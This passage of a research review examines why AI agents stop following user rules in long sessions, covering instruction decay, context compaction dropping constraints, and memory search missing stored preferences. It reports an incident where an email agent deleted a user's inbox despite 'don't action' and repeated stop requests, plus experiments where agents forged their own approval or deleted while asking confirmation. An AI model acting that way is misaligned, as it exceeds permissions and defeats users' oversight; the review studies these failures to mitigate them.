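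*AGENTIF* (2025) used longer instructions from agent applications, and its results fall between the two. Performance generally declined as instructions grew longer and as they contained more constraints. But the benchmark compared different instructions, so the longer ones may also have contained harder constraints.

### Whether prohibitions fade

Whether an agent breaks a rule may also depend on the type of rule. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that agents follow prohibitions less as a conversation gets longer but keep following requirements. In simulated debugging sessions, models read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as quoting an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points. Between the 5th and 25th turn, the user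 asked for a detailed incident report, and code checked the report against all eight rules.

Mistral Large 3's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, though the incident number appeared every time. The conversations were far shorter than the models' limits, so the policy was still in the context.

Gamage's data support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. The study covered 12 models but recorded results for individual rules in only four, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly every rule throughout. In the other three, most of the decline came from the bullet-point rule, while compliance with the prohibitions on headings, the first person and the word "however" stayed at 87% or higher. Qwen 3.5 followed one requirement, to end its reports with a tag, less than half the time, whatever the length of the conversation.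 The bullet-point rule, which read "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points" in the policy file, combined a requirement with a prohibition.

Gamage attributes the decline to attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier text when it produces the next word. As text accumulates, the policy receives less weight. But the study did not measure attention, and Gamage acknowledges that imitation could explain part of the result. Each incident number or bullet point in an earlier response is an example for the model to copy. McMillan's results don't fully fit either explanation. The "@tracked" rule is a requirement, and every compliant function gives the model an example to copy, yet compliance still fell.

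*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) also found that models complied less with rules about style and format as conversations ran to 50 turns. Some of the models lost the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew the context, so part of their decline may come from rules they could no longer see. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accepts much longer conversations, so its results are better evidence of models breaking rules they can still see. Its accuracy fell by up to 12% with a single rule, 25% with three rules given at the start, and 40% when the user added the rules one at a time. When users replaced a rule with a new one, the models' average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. A long conversation therefore doesn't by itself stop a model from following a rule that the user has just stated.

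In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) found almost the opposite of Gamage's pattern. Mittal gave three models a writing task with a formatting rule, then added other work, such as a maths problem. Compliance barely fell for rules against using commas or particular words. It fell most for rules about how to end the response, dropping by 50 points for a required closing phrase in DeepSeek-V3.1. The individual figures are rough because each type of rule had only six prompts, but Qwen's missing closing tag in Gamage's experiment fits the same pattern.

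Across the two studies, rules seem most vulnerable when they oppose what the model would normally write at that point, as with bullet points in an incident report, or when they call for action only after a lot of other work. These conditions may be a better way to distinguish rules than "do" and "don't". If so, both running examples are at risk, because the occasion to push to main comes at the end of a programming task, and "ask before emailing clients" requires the agent to stop just before the step that would complete its work.

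This remains a hypothesis, because all of these studies used rules about text or code comments. Gamage states that nobody has tested whether a rule such as "never reveal API keys" fades at the same rate. A model might follow a rule about clients more reliably than one about bullet points, and none of these experiments tested rules about email or purchases.

### Following rules and doing the task well

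In mathematics tests reported in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), eight models on average satisfied more than 94% of the added constraints but scored only 84% for solving the problems under those constraints.

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an agent completed its tasks, but not whether it followed its rules. The researchers gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, different rule files for 58 programming tasks that it had solved in one or two of three earlier attempts. It solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules, 63.8% with either expert-written rules or rules drawn at random from public projects, and 56.9% with rules whose sentences had been shuffled. The researchers suggest that having a rule file makes the model work more carefully, almost regardless of what the file contains.

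The evidence for any benefit is weak. No rule file did significantly better than having none, so the researchers relied on all seven versions beating the baseline. But they compared all seven with the same 58 baseline runs, and a baseline that was low by chance would make every version look good. In their next experiment, the agent without rules solved an average of 60.3% of the same tasks over three sets of runs. Only two of the seven rule files had scored higher than that.

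Zhang and colleagues also removed rules one at a time from an 18-rule file. Removing any of three rules lowered the success rate by more than 5 points, and all three were prohibitions, such as not refactoring (restructuring) unrelated code. Removing any of four others raised it by more than 5 points, and all four were positive instructions, such as following the existing code style. The other eleven rules made little difference.

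So prohibitions were the only rules that helped individually in the removal test. With 35 tasks, however, a change of just over 5 points means two tasks, and the pattern disappears if the threshold rises to 10 points. Another test gave a conflicting result for one of the three helpful rules, the ban on installing new dependencies. When the researchers applied each rule on its own to 17 tasks that the agent had previously solved, this ban was among the most harmful, with four tasks failing.

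Even if this result were robust, it would not show that agents obey prohibitions more reliably. The tests check whether the code works, so an agent could pass them after ignoring every rule in the file. A rule like "never push to main" would look useless by this measure even if the agent always followed it.

### The usual writing advice

McMillan's data do not support Anthropic's recommended limit of 200 lines for each CLAUDE.md, at least for a simple rule. The 25-line file had the lowest compliance rate of the four tested. Zhang and colleagues also found no drop in task success with up to 50 rules. Eliav's results give a better reason to prune, which is to reduce the number of rules that apply to the same piece of work. Deleting six other rules about Git probably improves compliance with "never push to main" more than deleting a description of the folder structure. McMillan did not test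 files of several thousand lines, where length itself may matter.

Putting important rules at the top is harmless, but any benefit is probably small in a file of ordinary size. Order matters more in very long lists. Kutomanov reports that models in IFScale broke later instructions noticeably more often than earlier ones when given 150 to 200 instructions, but the difference faded in even longer lists. Kutomanov also describes an experiment in which GPT-4 favoured the early items in a list and Llama 3 8B favoured the late ones. Eliav found that models also differed in whether rules worked better in the system prompt or in the user's message, and found no reliable advantage for Markdown headings and bullets over plain text.

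The evidence that capitals help a model follow a rule is indirect. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) found that capitalising one word in an ordinary sentence could draw a model's attention to that word. The score for matching the intended word reached up to 93.0%, compared with 10.8% to 12.8% when the whole sentence had uniform case. This suggests that capitals work by contrast, so a file that capitalises every rule would lose the benefit. But the experiment measured which word stood out, not whether a model obeyed an instruction. Whether "NEVER push to main" works better than "Never push to main" appears to be untested.

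Tsuchida and colleagues tested sentence structure more directly. Of their four wordings, Claude Opus 5 followed the direct instruction most often and the conditional one least often, a gap of about 14 points. Adding a reason made no significant difference for Opus 5, but it lowered compliance for Claude Sonnet 5 and raised it for gpt-oss-120b, so explaining a rule does not reliably increase compliance. A reason may still help an agent judge an unclear case, such as whether merging through a website counts as pushing to main, but the marker rule requires no such judgment.

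Phrasing the rule as a prohibition lowered compliance for Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, but this doesn't show that prohibitions are worse in general. The marker rule asks for an addition, so the negative version presumably had to forbid leaving the comment out, which is an awkward way to make the request. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), one instruction using "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 points compared with a positive version, but another "avoid" wording did about as well as the positive one. Moving the key word later in a positive instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the worst negative wording. Clear and compact phrasing may therefore matter more than whether a rule says "do" or "don't".

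Firm verbs are a sensible default when writing rules for an agent. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested seven verbs, from "requires" to "encourages", and GPT-OSS complied every time with all of them. Qwen 3.5 complied less only when the rule used "encourages", and its compliance fell to 64% when nothing enforced the rule. Some models may therefore take "prefer not to email clients without checking" as permission to skip the check.

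Some evidence supports repeating a rule close to the moment it matters. Kutomanov cites an experiment with conversations about images in which restating all the formatting requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. Mittal restored compliance to between 90% and 100% by adding a heading marked "IMPORTANT" and a closing reminder. But that version also dropped the original writing task and left the model with only the added task, so the reminder may explain less of the improvement than Mittal suggests. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every few turns but reports no experiment testing this. McMillan suggests using hooks to repeat rules during coding sessions, which is also untested.

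## Why does a constraint disappear during a long task?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to go through her email. The agent ran on her Mac mini in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced. The agent started deleting emails anyway. She told it to stop several times, but it continued, so she ran to the computer to shut it down. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that hundreds of emails were lost, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

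Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Her explanation is plausible but not established. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and she told people she had not yet worked out whether she had missed something, according to Windows Central. Compaction alone also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after messages she had just sent. Controlled experiments have since shown that compaction can cause this kind of failure.

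### From a full context to a short summary

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Developers measure the limit in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Every email or file that an agent opens uses up some of the limit, so a long task eventually fills the context. Compaction then usually works as follows:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the context and starts compaction at a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the limit.
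2. It sends the history to a model, often the one doing the task, with a request for a summary.
3. The model writes the summary, which is very short compared with the original. In one set of tests, 100,000 tokens became between about 350 and 860.
4. The harness starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also keep recent messages or reload certain files.
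5. When the context fills up again, the model writes the next summary from the previous one plus whatever has happened since.

A rule that is missing from the first summary therefore stays missing, unless somebody restates it or the harness reloads it from elsewhere.

The wording of the summary request helps explain why the goal usually survives and the rule often does not. Anthropic's default prompt asks for anything that would help the agent make progress on the task, including its current state and next steps. An agent can't continue clearing an inbox without knowing that this is its task, but it can continue, incorrectly, without knowing that it must wait for approval. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models take this difference into account when they write summaries.

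The summary is also written before it is clear what will matter later. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined compaction failures in coding and web research and found that about 90% were omissions. The rest included summaries that altered the information they kept. In one case, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another, but the instruction in the summary was to remove the function everywhere. A standing constraint could likewise stay in the summary but lose its scope or exceptions.

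### Repeating the inbox case

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on Yue's report. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, with the constraint "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion.

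The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary left out the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the constraint. These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions continued from only 20 different summaries.

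OpenClaw's prompt includes a "Constraints & Preferences" section where the model is supposed to list any that the user mentioned. The model still omitted this constraint three-quarters of the time. In the session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the model summarized the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked for suggestions rather than action.

### When the next request tests the rule

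*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the same failure across more models and rules. Each test began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Some routine work followed, and then the user asked for something the rule forbade. The agent had to respond with a single action, and code checked whether that action broke the rule. Chen tested each of nine rules three times in every combination of seven models and seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

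No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%. This comparison rests on 378 of the 1,323 episodes, because the others tested different conditions. The rate after compaction was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. When Chen gave the models no rule, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction removed most of the rule's effect.

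Chen also remarks that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek's rate was 59% after compaction and 37% without any rule. With 27 episodes in each condition, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The better evidence comes from checking whether each summary still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% when it did and 38% when it did not. Those figures include runs in which Chen had planted text to push the rule out. In a separate check of 81 episodes, the violation rate was 0% with the rule and 40% without it. An experiment with GLM-5.1 directly tested whether losing the rule caused the violations. A summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and the same summary with the rule put back led to none.

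Chen's agents complied perfectly before compaction, but their sessions were only a few thousand tokens long and ended in one clear choice. Agents in longer, messier tasks often break rules that they can still see. Chen's summaries were also unusually short. Lowering the maximum length from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%. But most tests involved only one compaction, and violations reached 78% when Chen compacted the same history four times.

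### Who writes the summary

To test whether GLM-5.1 scored perfectly because it is unusually obedient, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five rules that were specific to an organisation. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 runs per combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
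| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in about half of the runs when it received another model's summary. It had seemed to follow the rule because its own summaries kept it. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. The summariser does matter more, but the top row shows that the agent also matters. When both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did.

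A vendor could change which model writes the summaries, perhaps to save money, and thereby affect how reliably an agent follows its rules, even if the agent's own model stays the same. Testing the agent in short sessions would not detect the difference.

### Rules that only the user would know

Compaction raised violations of Chen's five organisation-specific rules by an average of 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for the four general safety norms.

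| Rule | Increase in violations after compaction (points) |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Do not email people outside the company | 62 |
| Send status reports through the approved channel | 43 |
| Do not spend more than $100 | 43 |
| Use only the approved server region | 33 |
| Do not delete production data | 14 |
| Do not read private access keys | 10 |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
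| Do not switch off audit logging | 0 |

Models learn in training to refuse many requests of the last four kinds, so they often refuse even when the written rule is gone. They don't learn in training that a particular company limits purchases to $100. "Ask before emailing clients" is also vulnerable, because emailing a client is normally helpful. "Never push to main" is probably in between, since many programmers follow that convention and a model may have picked it up. An agent's refusal to leak a password after three hours of work is therefore weak evidence that it still has its user's own rules.

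In the same experiment, the effect of compaction depended on where the harness put a rule. Chen gave three models the organisation-specific rules in four ways and then compacted the history. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was an entry in memory and 33 when it came from a tool. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message. That last result was nearly guaranteed by the design, because the harness kept the system message and summarised the rest. Saving a rule to memory therefore offers little protection if the harness loads the memory once and then summarises it with everything else. The text of CLAUDE.md, which reaches the model as a user message, would be at the same risk if Claude Code did not reload it.

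### The 17% figure

Wang and colleagues found that users' constraints survive compaction about 17% of the time on average. Salle and colleagues cite this finding from an earlier version of the paper, which had a slightly different title. The current version still gives the same average.

The average comes from a much larger test than the inbox experiment. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 *side constraints*, their term for a user's instructions about how to do a task rather than what it should achieve. Examples are "show me what you're about to do and wait for my go-ahead" and "use metric, not imperial". They added each one to the first user message of long histories from three settings, compacted the histories in several ways, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the constraint was still there. The judge agreed with a human on all 50 cases that both examined.

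| Compaction method | Agents using tools | Long research tasks | Long chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods that do not use a model to write a summary | 0–0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries by open-weight models | 2–36% | 1–20% | 0–3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with Anthropic's prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt | 88% | 98% | 7% |

The 17% matches the plain average of all 24 combinations of method and setting. Without the two methods that kept almost nothing, the average is about 23%. For GPT-5.4-mini alone it is about 50%, but its histories were longer, so that figure is not directly comparable. With one model and one prompt, a rule's chance of surviving was 98% in research tasks and 7% in chats, so 17% is not a reliable estimate for any given product.

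The chats were particularly hard because each one joined about 128 separate conversations, with the constraint at the start. Few people work like that, though someone who keeps one chat open for months may come close.

A constraint's position in the session clearly affected whether it survived compaction. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, a constraint in the first message of a tool-using session survived 36% of the time, one in the middle 57%, and one in the last message before compaction 80%. Prefacing a constraint with "This is an important constraint" or "For the rest of this session" also helped, but using both was little better than using one. Repeating a constraint helped most over the first ten or so mentions. No wording made constraints survive reliably, and rules about how to work, such as always searching the web before answering, tended to survive least often.

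Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real requests for software changes. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them. Yet a model asked to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant response chose the compliant one 80% to 86% of the time, even with a method that had kept fewer than 1% of the constraints. Many real constraints evidently require what a model would do anyway, so losing the text often changes nothing and matters only for constraints that go against the model's default behavior.

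### Lost rules behind steady scores

Most of the summarisers in that test were fairly small models. Salle and colleagues used stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on programming and research tasks that ran for hours. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild an existing program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message.

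The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Averaged over all compactions, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.73. GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted far more often than Opus 4.6, at least at the lowest threshold. The later averages therefore come disproportionately from models that lost most of the rules at the start, which probably accounts for some of the apparent increase in omissions.

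Task scores, meanwhile, hardly changed for the two models with the largest context limits, whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex was an exception, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above on a benchmark that involves reproducing research papers. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The goal stays fixed and the agent saves its work in files, so an agent that has lost its notes can still see what it has built, but the files don't show that it was supposed to stay off the internet. A vendor that tunes compaction to preserve benchmark scores may therefore not notice that compaction is discarding rules.

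Real sessions have the same imbalance. Salle and colleagues took 44 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, extracted 269 constraints that were in force just before a compaction, and checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the feature requirements, which describe what to build, compared with 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the exclusions, such as "don't touch X". Standing constraints mostly fall into the last two groups, which were dropped about six times as often as feature requirements.

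Overall, 81% of the constraints survived, far more than the 17% average or the 28.6% maximum in the other study. The sessions came from Claude Code, the summaries covered real work in progress, and over a third of the constraints were feature requirements, which rarely disappear. A second, stricter judge put survival at 75.5%. These figures are probably a better guide than 17% for users of current coding agents, but they cover only one compaction. If a rule about how to work had a 64% chance of surviving each compaction, and each loss were permanent and independent, it would have about a 26% chance of surviving three.

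### How often a lost rule leads to a violation

Salle and colleagues are more cautious than Chen about whether dropping a rule from the summary leads agents to break it. In ProgramBench, they checked whether agents broke each rule between one compaction and the next. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the real sessions, counting only constraints that became relevant again, agents broke 29% of the dropped constraints (7 of 24) and 19% of the kept ones (26 of 137). Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant. In 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it first did so before any compaction.

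The two studies are compatible. Every one of Chen's tests ended with a request that the rule prohibited, so they show what happens when an agent has occasion to break a rule. Salle and colleagues' results also reflect how seldom that occasion arises. Half of the dropped constraints in the real sessions never became relevant again. A consultant's agent could lose the rule "ask before emailing clients" in most long sessions without the consultant noticing for weeks, until a task called for an email. The rarity of violations is somewhat reassuring for a rule about code style, but much less so for a rule where a single violation would do serious harm.

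### Putting the rule back

If the rule disappears because the summary omits it, the harness can store the rule separately and insert its exact words into the context after every compaction. Chen calls this *constraint pinning*. It reduced violations to zero in all seven models, and each insertion added about 47 tokens. It also worked when the relevant rule was one of 16. Agents with a pinned rule still completed 99% of similar requests that the rule allowed, such as an email to a colleague.

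The inbox experiment had more mixed results. When Wang and colleagues repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Chen's agents made a single decision right after the rule was restated, whereas the inbox agent had to work through hundreds of emails while the user kept telling it to continue. Pinning keeps the constraint from going missing, but agents can still break a rule that is in their context.

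Restating a constraint after compaction may even work better than keeping the full history. In Wang and colleagues' larger test, a model chose between two responses, and without any constraint it picked the compliant one about half the time. With the full history and the constraint at the top, it did so 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the setting. With a compacted history and the constraint added at the end, it did so more than 93% of the time. The benefit presumably comes from placing the constraint right before the decision, and would shrink as new text accumulates.

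Pinning requires someone to identify the rule first. That is easy for a line in an instruction file and harder for a remark in conversation. Wang and colleagues therefore had a small model check each user message for lasting constraints as it arrived and add any it found to a separate list, which the harness attached to each summary. Between 90% and 95% of the constraints survived, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Telling the summariser to preserve every constraint helped much less. In the long chats, it raised survival from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another.

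The extractor was weakest on constraints about actions, which matter most for delegated work. It caught 88% of them on average and 83% in the chats. The test constraints were also easy to recognise because each began with "For the rest of this session", which users often leave unsaid. The extractor discards uncertain cases, so it might miss a bare "check with me first". The procedure adds new constraints to the list and skips duplicates, but it has no step for removing a constraint that the user has withdrawn.

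Another approach is to check a summary before using it. Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, lets the agent continue with its full context while another model writes the summary. A judge then checks that the summary contains what the agent relied on in the meantime. Slipstream raised task accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. But the agent took only two to four steps on average while it waited for the summary, so the check seems poorly suited to catching the loss of a rule about client emails if no email comes up in those steps.

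### What the harness reloads

For most users, the practical remedy is to keep the rule in a file that the harness rereads after compaction. Claude Code automatically reloads most of what it loaded at the start of the session, including the project's main CLAUDE.md. According to the blog post *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), it also reloads any rules without a file pattern.

When Claude Code compacts a long conversation, it does not restore rules that load on demand, so Anthropic advises users who need such a rule to persist to remove its file pattern or move the rule to the main CLAUDE.md. Claude Code does restore skills, but it shortens the large ones. It also reopens up to five files that the agent had read or edited, starting with the most recently modified, but gives only the location of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. A user who asked the agent to read a long policy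 document at the start of a session can't assume that its text is still in the agent's context later.

Chen notes that Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages, which protects only the rules in those messages. In a test that used LangGraph, another framework for building agents, and a summarising step, violations occurred in 65% of runs with DeepSeek. They occurred in every run with a component of Microsoft's older AutoGen framework that keeps only the most recent messages.

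None of these studies measured how much Claude Code's reloading improves compliance. Pinning is the closest equivalent, and its results suggest that reloading should help considerably. But reloading doesn't help with a rule that exists only in the conversation, as Yue's did. After the deletions, her agent told her it had saved the approval requirement to memory as a hard rule. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* identifies the file as MEMORY.md and states that its contents effectively survive compaction. If she had put the instruction there before starting, the agent would probably still have had it when the inbox filled the context. Even then, the 13 deletions in the inbox experiment show that it might not have waited for her approval.

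## Does an agent recall a remembered preference when an action calls for it?

A rule in agent memory can restrain an agent only if the rule is in the context when the agent chooses its action. Some products load every saved note into each session. Others search a separate store for the few notes that seem relevant, so a saved rule may be missing from the context when it applies. *Prospective memory* is psychologists' term for carrying out an intention at the right later time, as distinct from recalling the intention when asked. *PM-Bench* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents by adapting a psychological test called Virtual Week. An ask-first rule, such as one about sending email, depends on prospective memory because nobody reminds the agent of the rule just before it acts.

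### How a search finds a note or misses it

Suppose a consultant tells her assistant in March to "ask before emailing clients", and the assistant saves the sentence as a note. In June she types "send Dana the revised quote". A typical search then runs as follows:

1. An embedding model has already converted the note into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar lists.
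2. The system converts the new request into an embedding in the same way.
3. It compares the request with every note. The usual measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|) for two lists a and b, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.
4. It drops notes below a threshold and adds the closest of the rest to the context. *CALMem* (2026), a memory system for chat assistants, uses a threshold of 0.4 and returns five results by default.
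5. The model reads the request and the notes together, and has to see that one of them bears on its next action.

The consultant's request doesn't mention clients, email or permission. The rule might therefore score only 0.3 for similarity to the request, while a note that "Dana likes quotes as PDFs" scores 0.7 (both numbers are invented). The system would insert the PDF note and leave out the rule, and Dana would receive a quote as a PDF that the consultant had not approved. *Towards Root Memory* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, in which the search finds a note that sounds like the request instead of the note that logically matters. The search can miss rules about format for the same reason. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, point out that a rule about writing "USD" next to amounts has no similarity to a company's name.

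Even if the search finds the rule, the agent must also know that Dana is a client. That fact may be in another note that the search missed, or only in the consultant's address book.

Loading every note each time removes the need to search, so the agent can't miss a note through a failed search. But the notes then take up context in every session, and the model has to pick out the relevant one from many others. CALMem combines the two approaches by searching past conversations and automatically loading facts that the user stated outright, because those should be available even if they barely resemble the request.

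### Answering a question about a fact and applying it

In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system could recall a personal fact when asked and whether it used the same fact when a request called for it. In each of the 125 tasks in their benchmark, InMind, a simulated user mentions a fact, such as a tree-nut allergy, partway through a long series of conversations. After 38 more sessions, the system gets a direct question ("what am I allergic to?") and an indirect request that the fact should affect, such as one for a recipe for macarons, which usually contain almond flour. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers in every arrangement.

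| Arrangement | Answered the direct question | Applied the fact to the indirect request |
|---|---|---|
| The fact placed next to the request | Not tested | 84.0% |
| One file of up to 200 lines, always loaded | 98.4% | 68.8% |
| Simple search over past conversations | 53.6–97.6% | 9.6–16.0% |
| Six dedicated memory systems | 76.0–100% | 3.2–14.4% |

The searching systems brought the fact into the model's context for at most 12% of the indirect requests. One system could search up to 15 times per request but applied the fact in only 4.8% or 7.2% of tasks, depending on the embedding model. Repeated searching helps little when every search starts from the wording of the request. To find the allergy, the system would have to consider that nuts might be a problem and search for that, just as the consultant's assistant would have to consider whether Dana is a client.

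These rates don't show how often memory fails in everyday use. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact resembled the request too closely, so the remaining tasks gave a similarity search almost nothing to match. Most of the tasks concern health and safety, none tests a permission rule, and the scoring did not penalise unnecessary warnings. But the request about Dana has the same structure as the one for macarons, so the large gap between loading and searching still matters for ask-first rules.

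The always-loaded file recovered most of the loss. It supported 98.4% of the direct answers, so it almost always contained the fact, and the rest of the loss probably arose because the model overlooked the fact among the other notes. MemoryOS, one of the six dedicated systems, also kept a user profile permanently in the context, but it applied the fact in at most 14.4% of tasks because the profile seldom contained the relevant one. How well a product that combines a profile with a search works therefore depends heavily on what it selects for the profile.

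### Preferences that are in view but go unused

A model can also ignore a preference that is already in its context and doesn't have to be searched for. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user might say "I don't like jazz" and later ask for things to do in New Orleans. It has 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions, each in one explicit and two implied versions. Unrelated conversation separates the preference from the question, but all of it stays in the context.

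After ten exchanges, most of the ten models followed the user's earlier preference in fewer than 10% of their answers. On questions about restaurants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each did so in 7% of answers, and o1-preview did so in 50%. A sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences, without repeating them, raised those figures to 45%, 91% and 98%. The models could often find and follow the preference, but often failed to do so without the reminder. After 300 exchanges, the reminder still brought o1-preview to 98%, but the other two stayed at 5% or below.

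Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, tested 15 models with PersonaMem, a set of multiple-choice questions about simulated users whose tastes changed over time. The leading models scored around 50% overall, while guessing would score 25%. According to the paper, models scored 60–70% when recalling facts and tracking changes but only 30–50% when using that knowledge in a new situation. But the average scores across all 15 models were much closer, at 46% for recalling facts and 43% for recommendations that suited the user. PersonaMem therefore supports the distinction between recall and use less clearly than InMind does.

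The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones haven't solved the problem. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested systems based on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a broader range of tasks, and their overall scores ranged from 47.7% to 53.7%. One task comes close to testing whether an assistant remembers a rule unprompted. The assistant must notice from the user's records that the user may be about to make a mistake, such as buying a train ticket to Newark when their flight leaves from JFK, and must stay silent when nothing is wrong. No system scored above 12.5% on this task.

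### Memory in agents that use tools

For an agent, using a preference usually means putting the right details into an action. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 400 requests that leave out details from earlier conversations, such as which flight "that flight" refers to. Agents were scored with F1, which combines the share of the agent's details that were correct with the share of the required details that it supplied. The best search method scored 30.7 out of 100, and giving the agents the right memories directly raised the score to 53.8. Search failures therefore accounted for about 23 points of the shortfall, and the agents lost another 46 even when they had the right memories. The agents ran on Qwen2.5 models, which are much weaker than newer ones.

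Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured how often an agent acts on a value in its context. Their tasks covered customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, and about half depended on a value from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund. In the hardest of these, the value had since changed. GPT-4.1 mini had the latest value in its context in 55 of these cases and acted on it in 30, a failure rate of 45%. Some of these failures came from confusing the old value with the new one, because the search tended to return both. A human check found that the automatic scoring sometimes missed values the agent had used in a different format.

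Giving an agent a user's full history also doesn't always work better than giving it a selection. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 66 tools for deliveries, local services and travel, and simulated 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 33.1% of tasks with each user's full history, 37.8% with notes that it maintained itself, and 32.0% with search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without extended reasoning, did best with the full history, completing 45.6%. Even then, it succeeded in all four attempts on only 26.7% of tasks, so an agent that respects a preference once may not do so the next time. The tasks also test skill with the tools, and the users' histories only imply their preferences, so the failures don't all come from forgetting something the user said.

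*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents MemPABench, the benchmark that comes closest to testing an ask-first rule. Four simulated users worked with an agent over 99 sessions. The agent then had to choose how to treat each user on 14 matters, including whether to act alone or ask for confirmation, at work and in private life. Random choices would have been right 45.2% of the time. Averaged over four models, agents chose correctly 49.6% of the time without memory, about 50% with any of three search systems, and 59.2% with an always-loaded file.

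When the agents made the choice, an applicable preference was in their context in 7 of 334 cases with a search, compared with 60 of 111 with the file. In two cases that the researchers traced in detail, every system had stored the preference, but none of the searches returned it.

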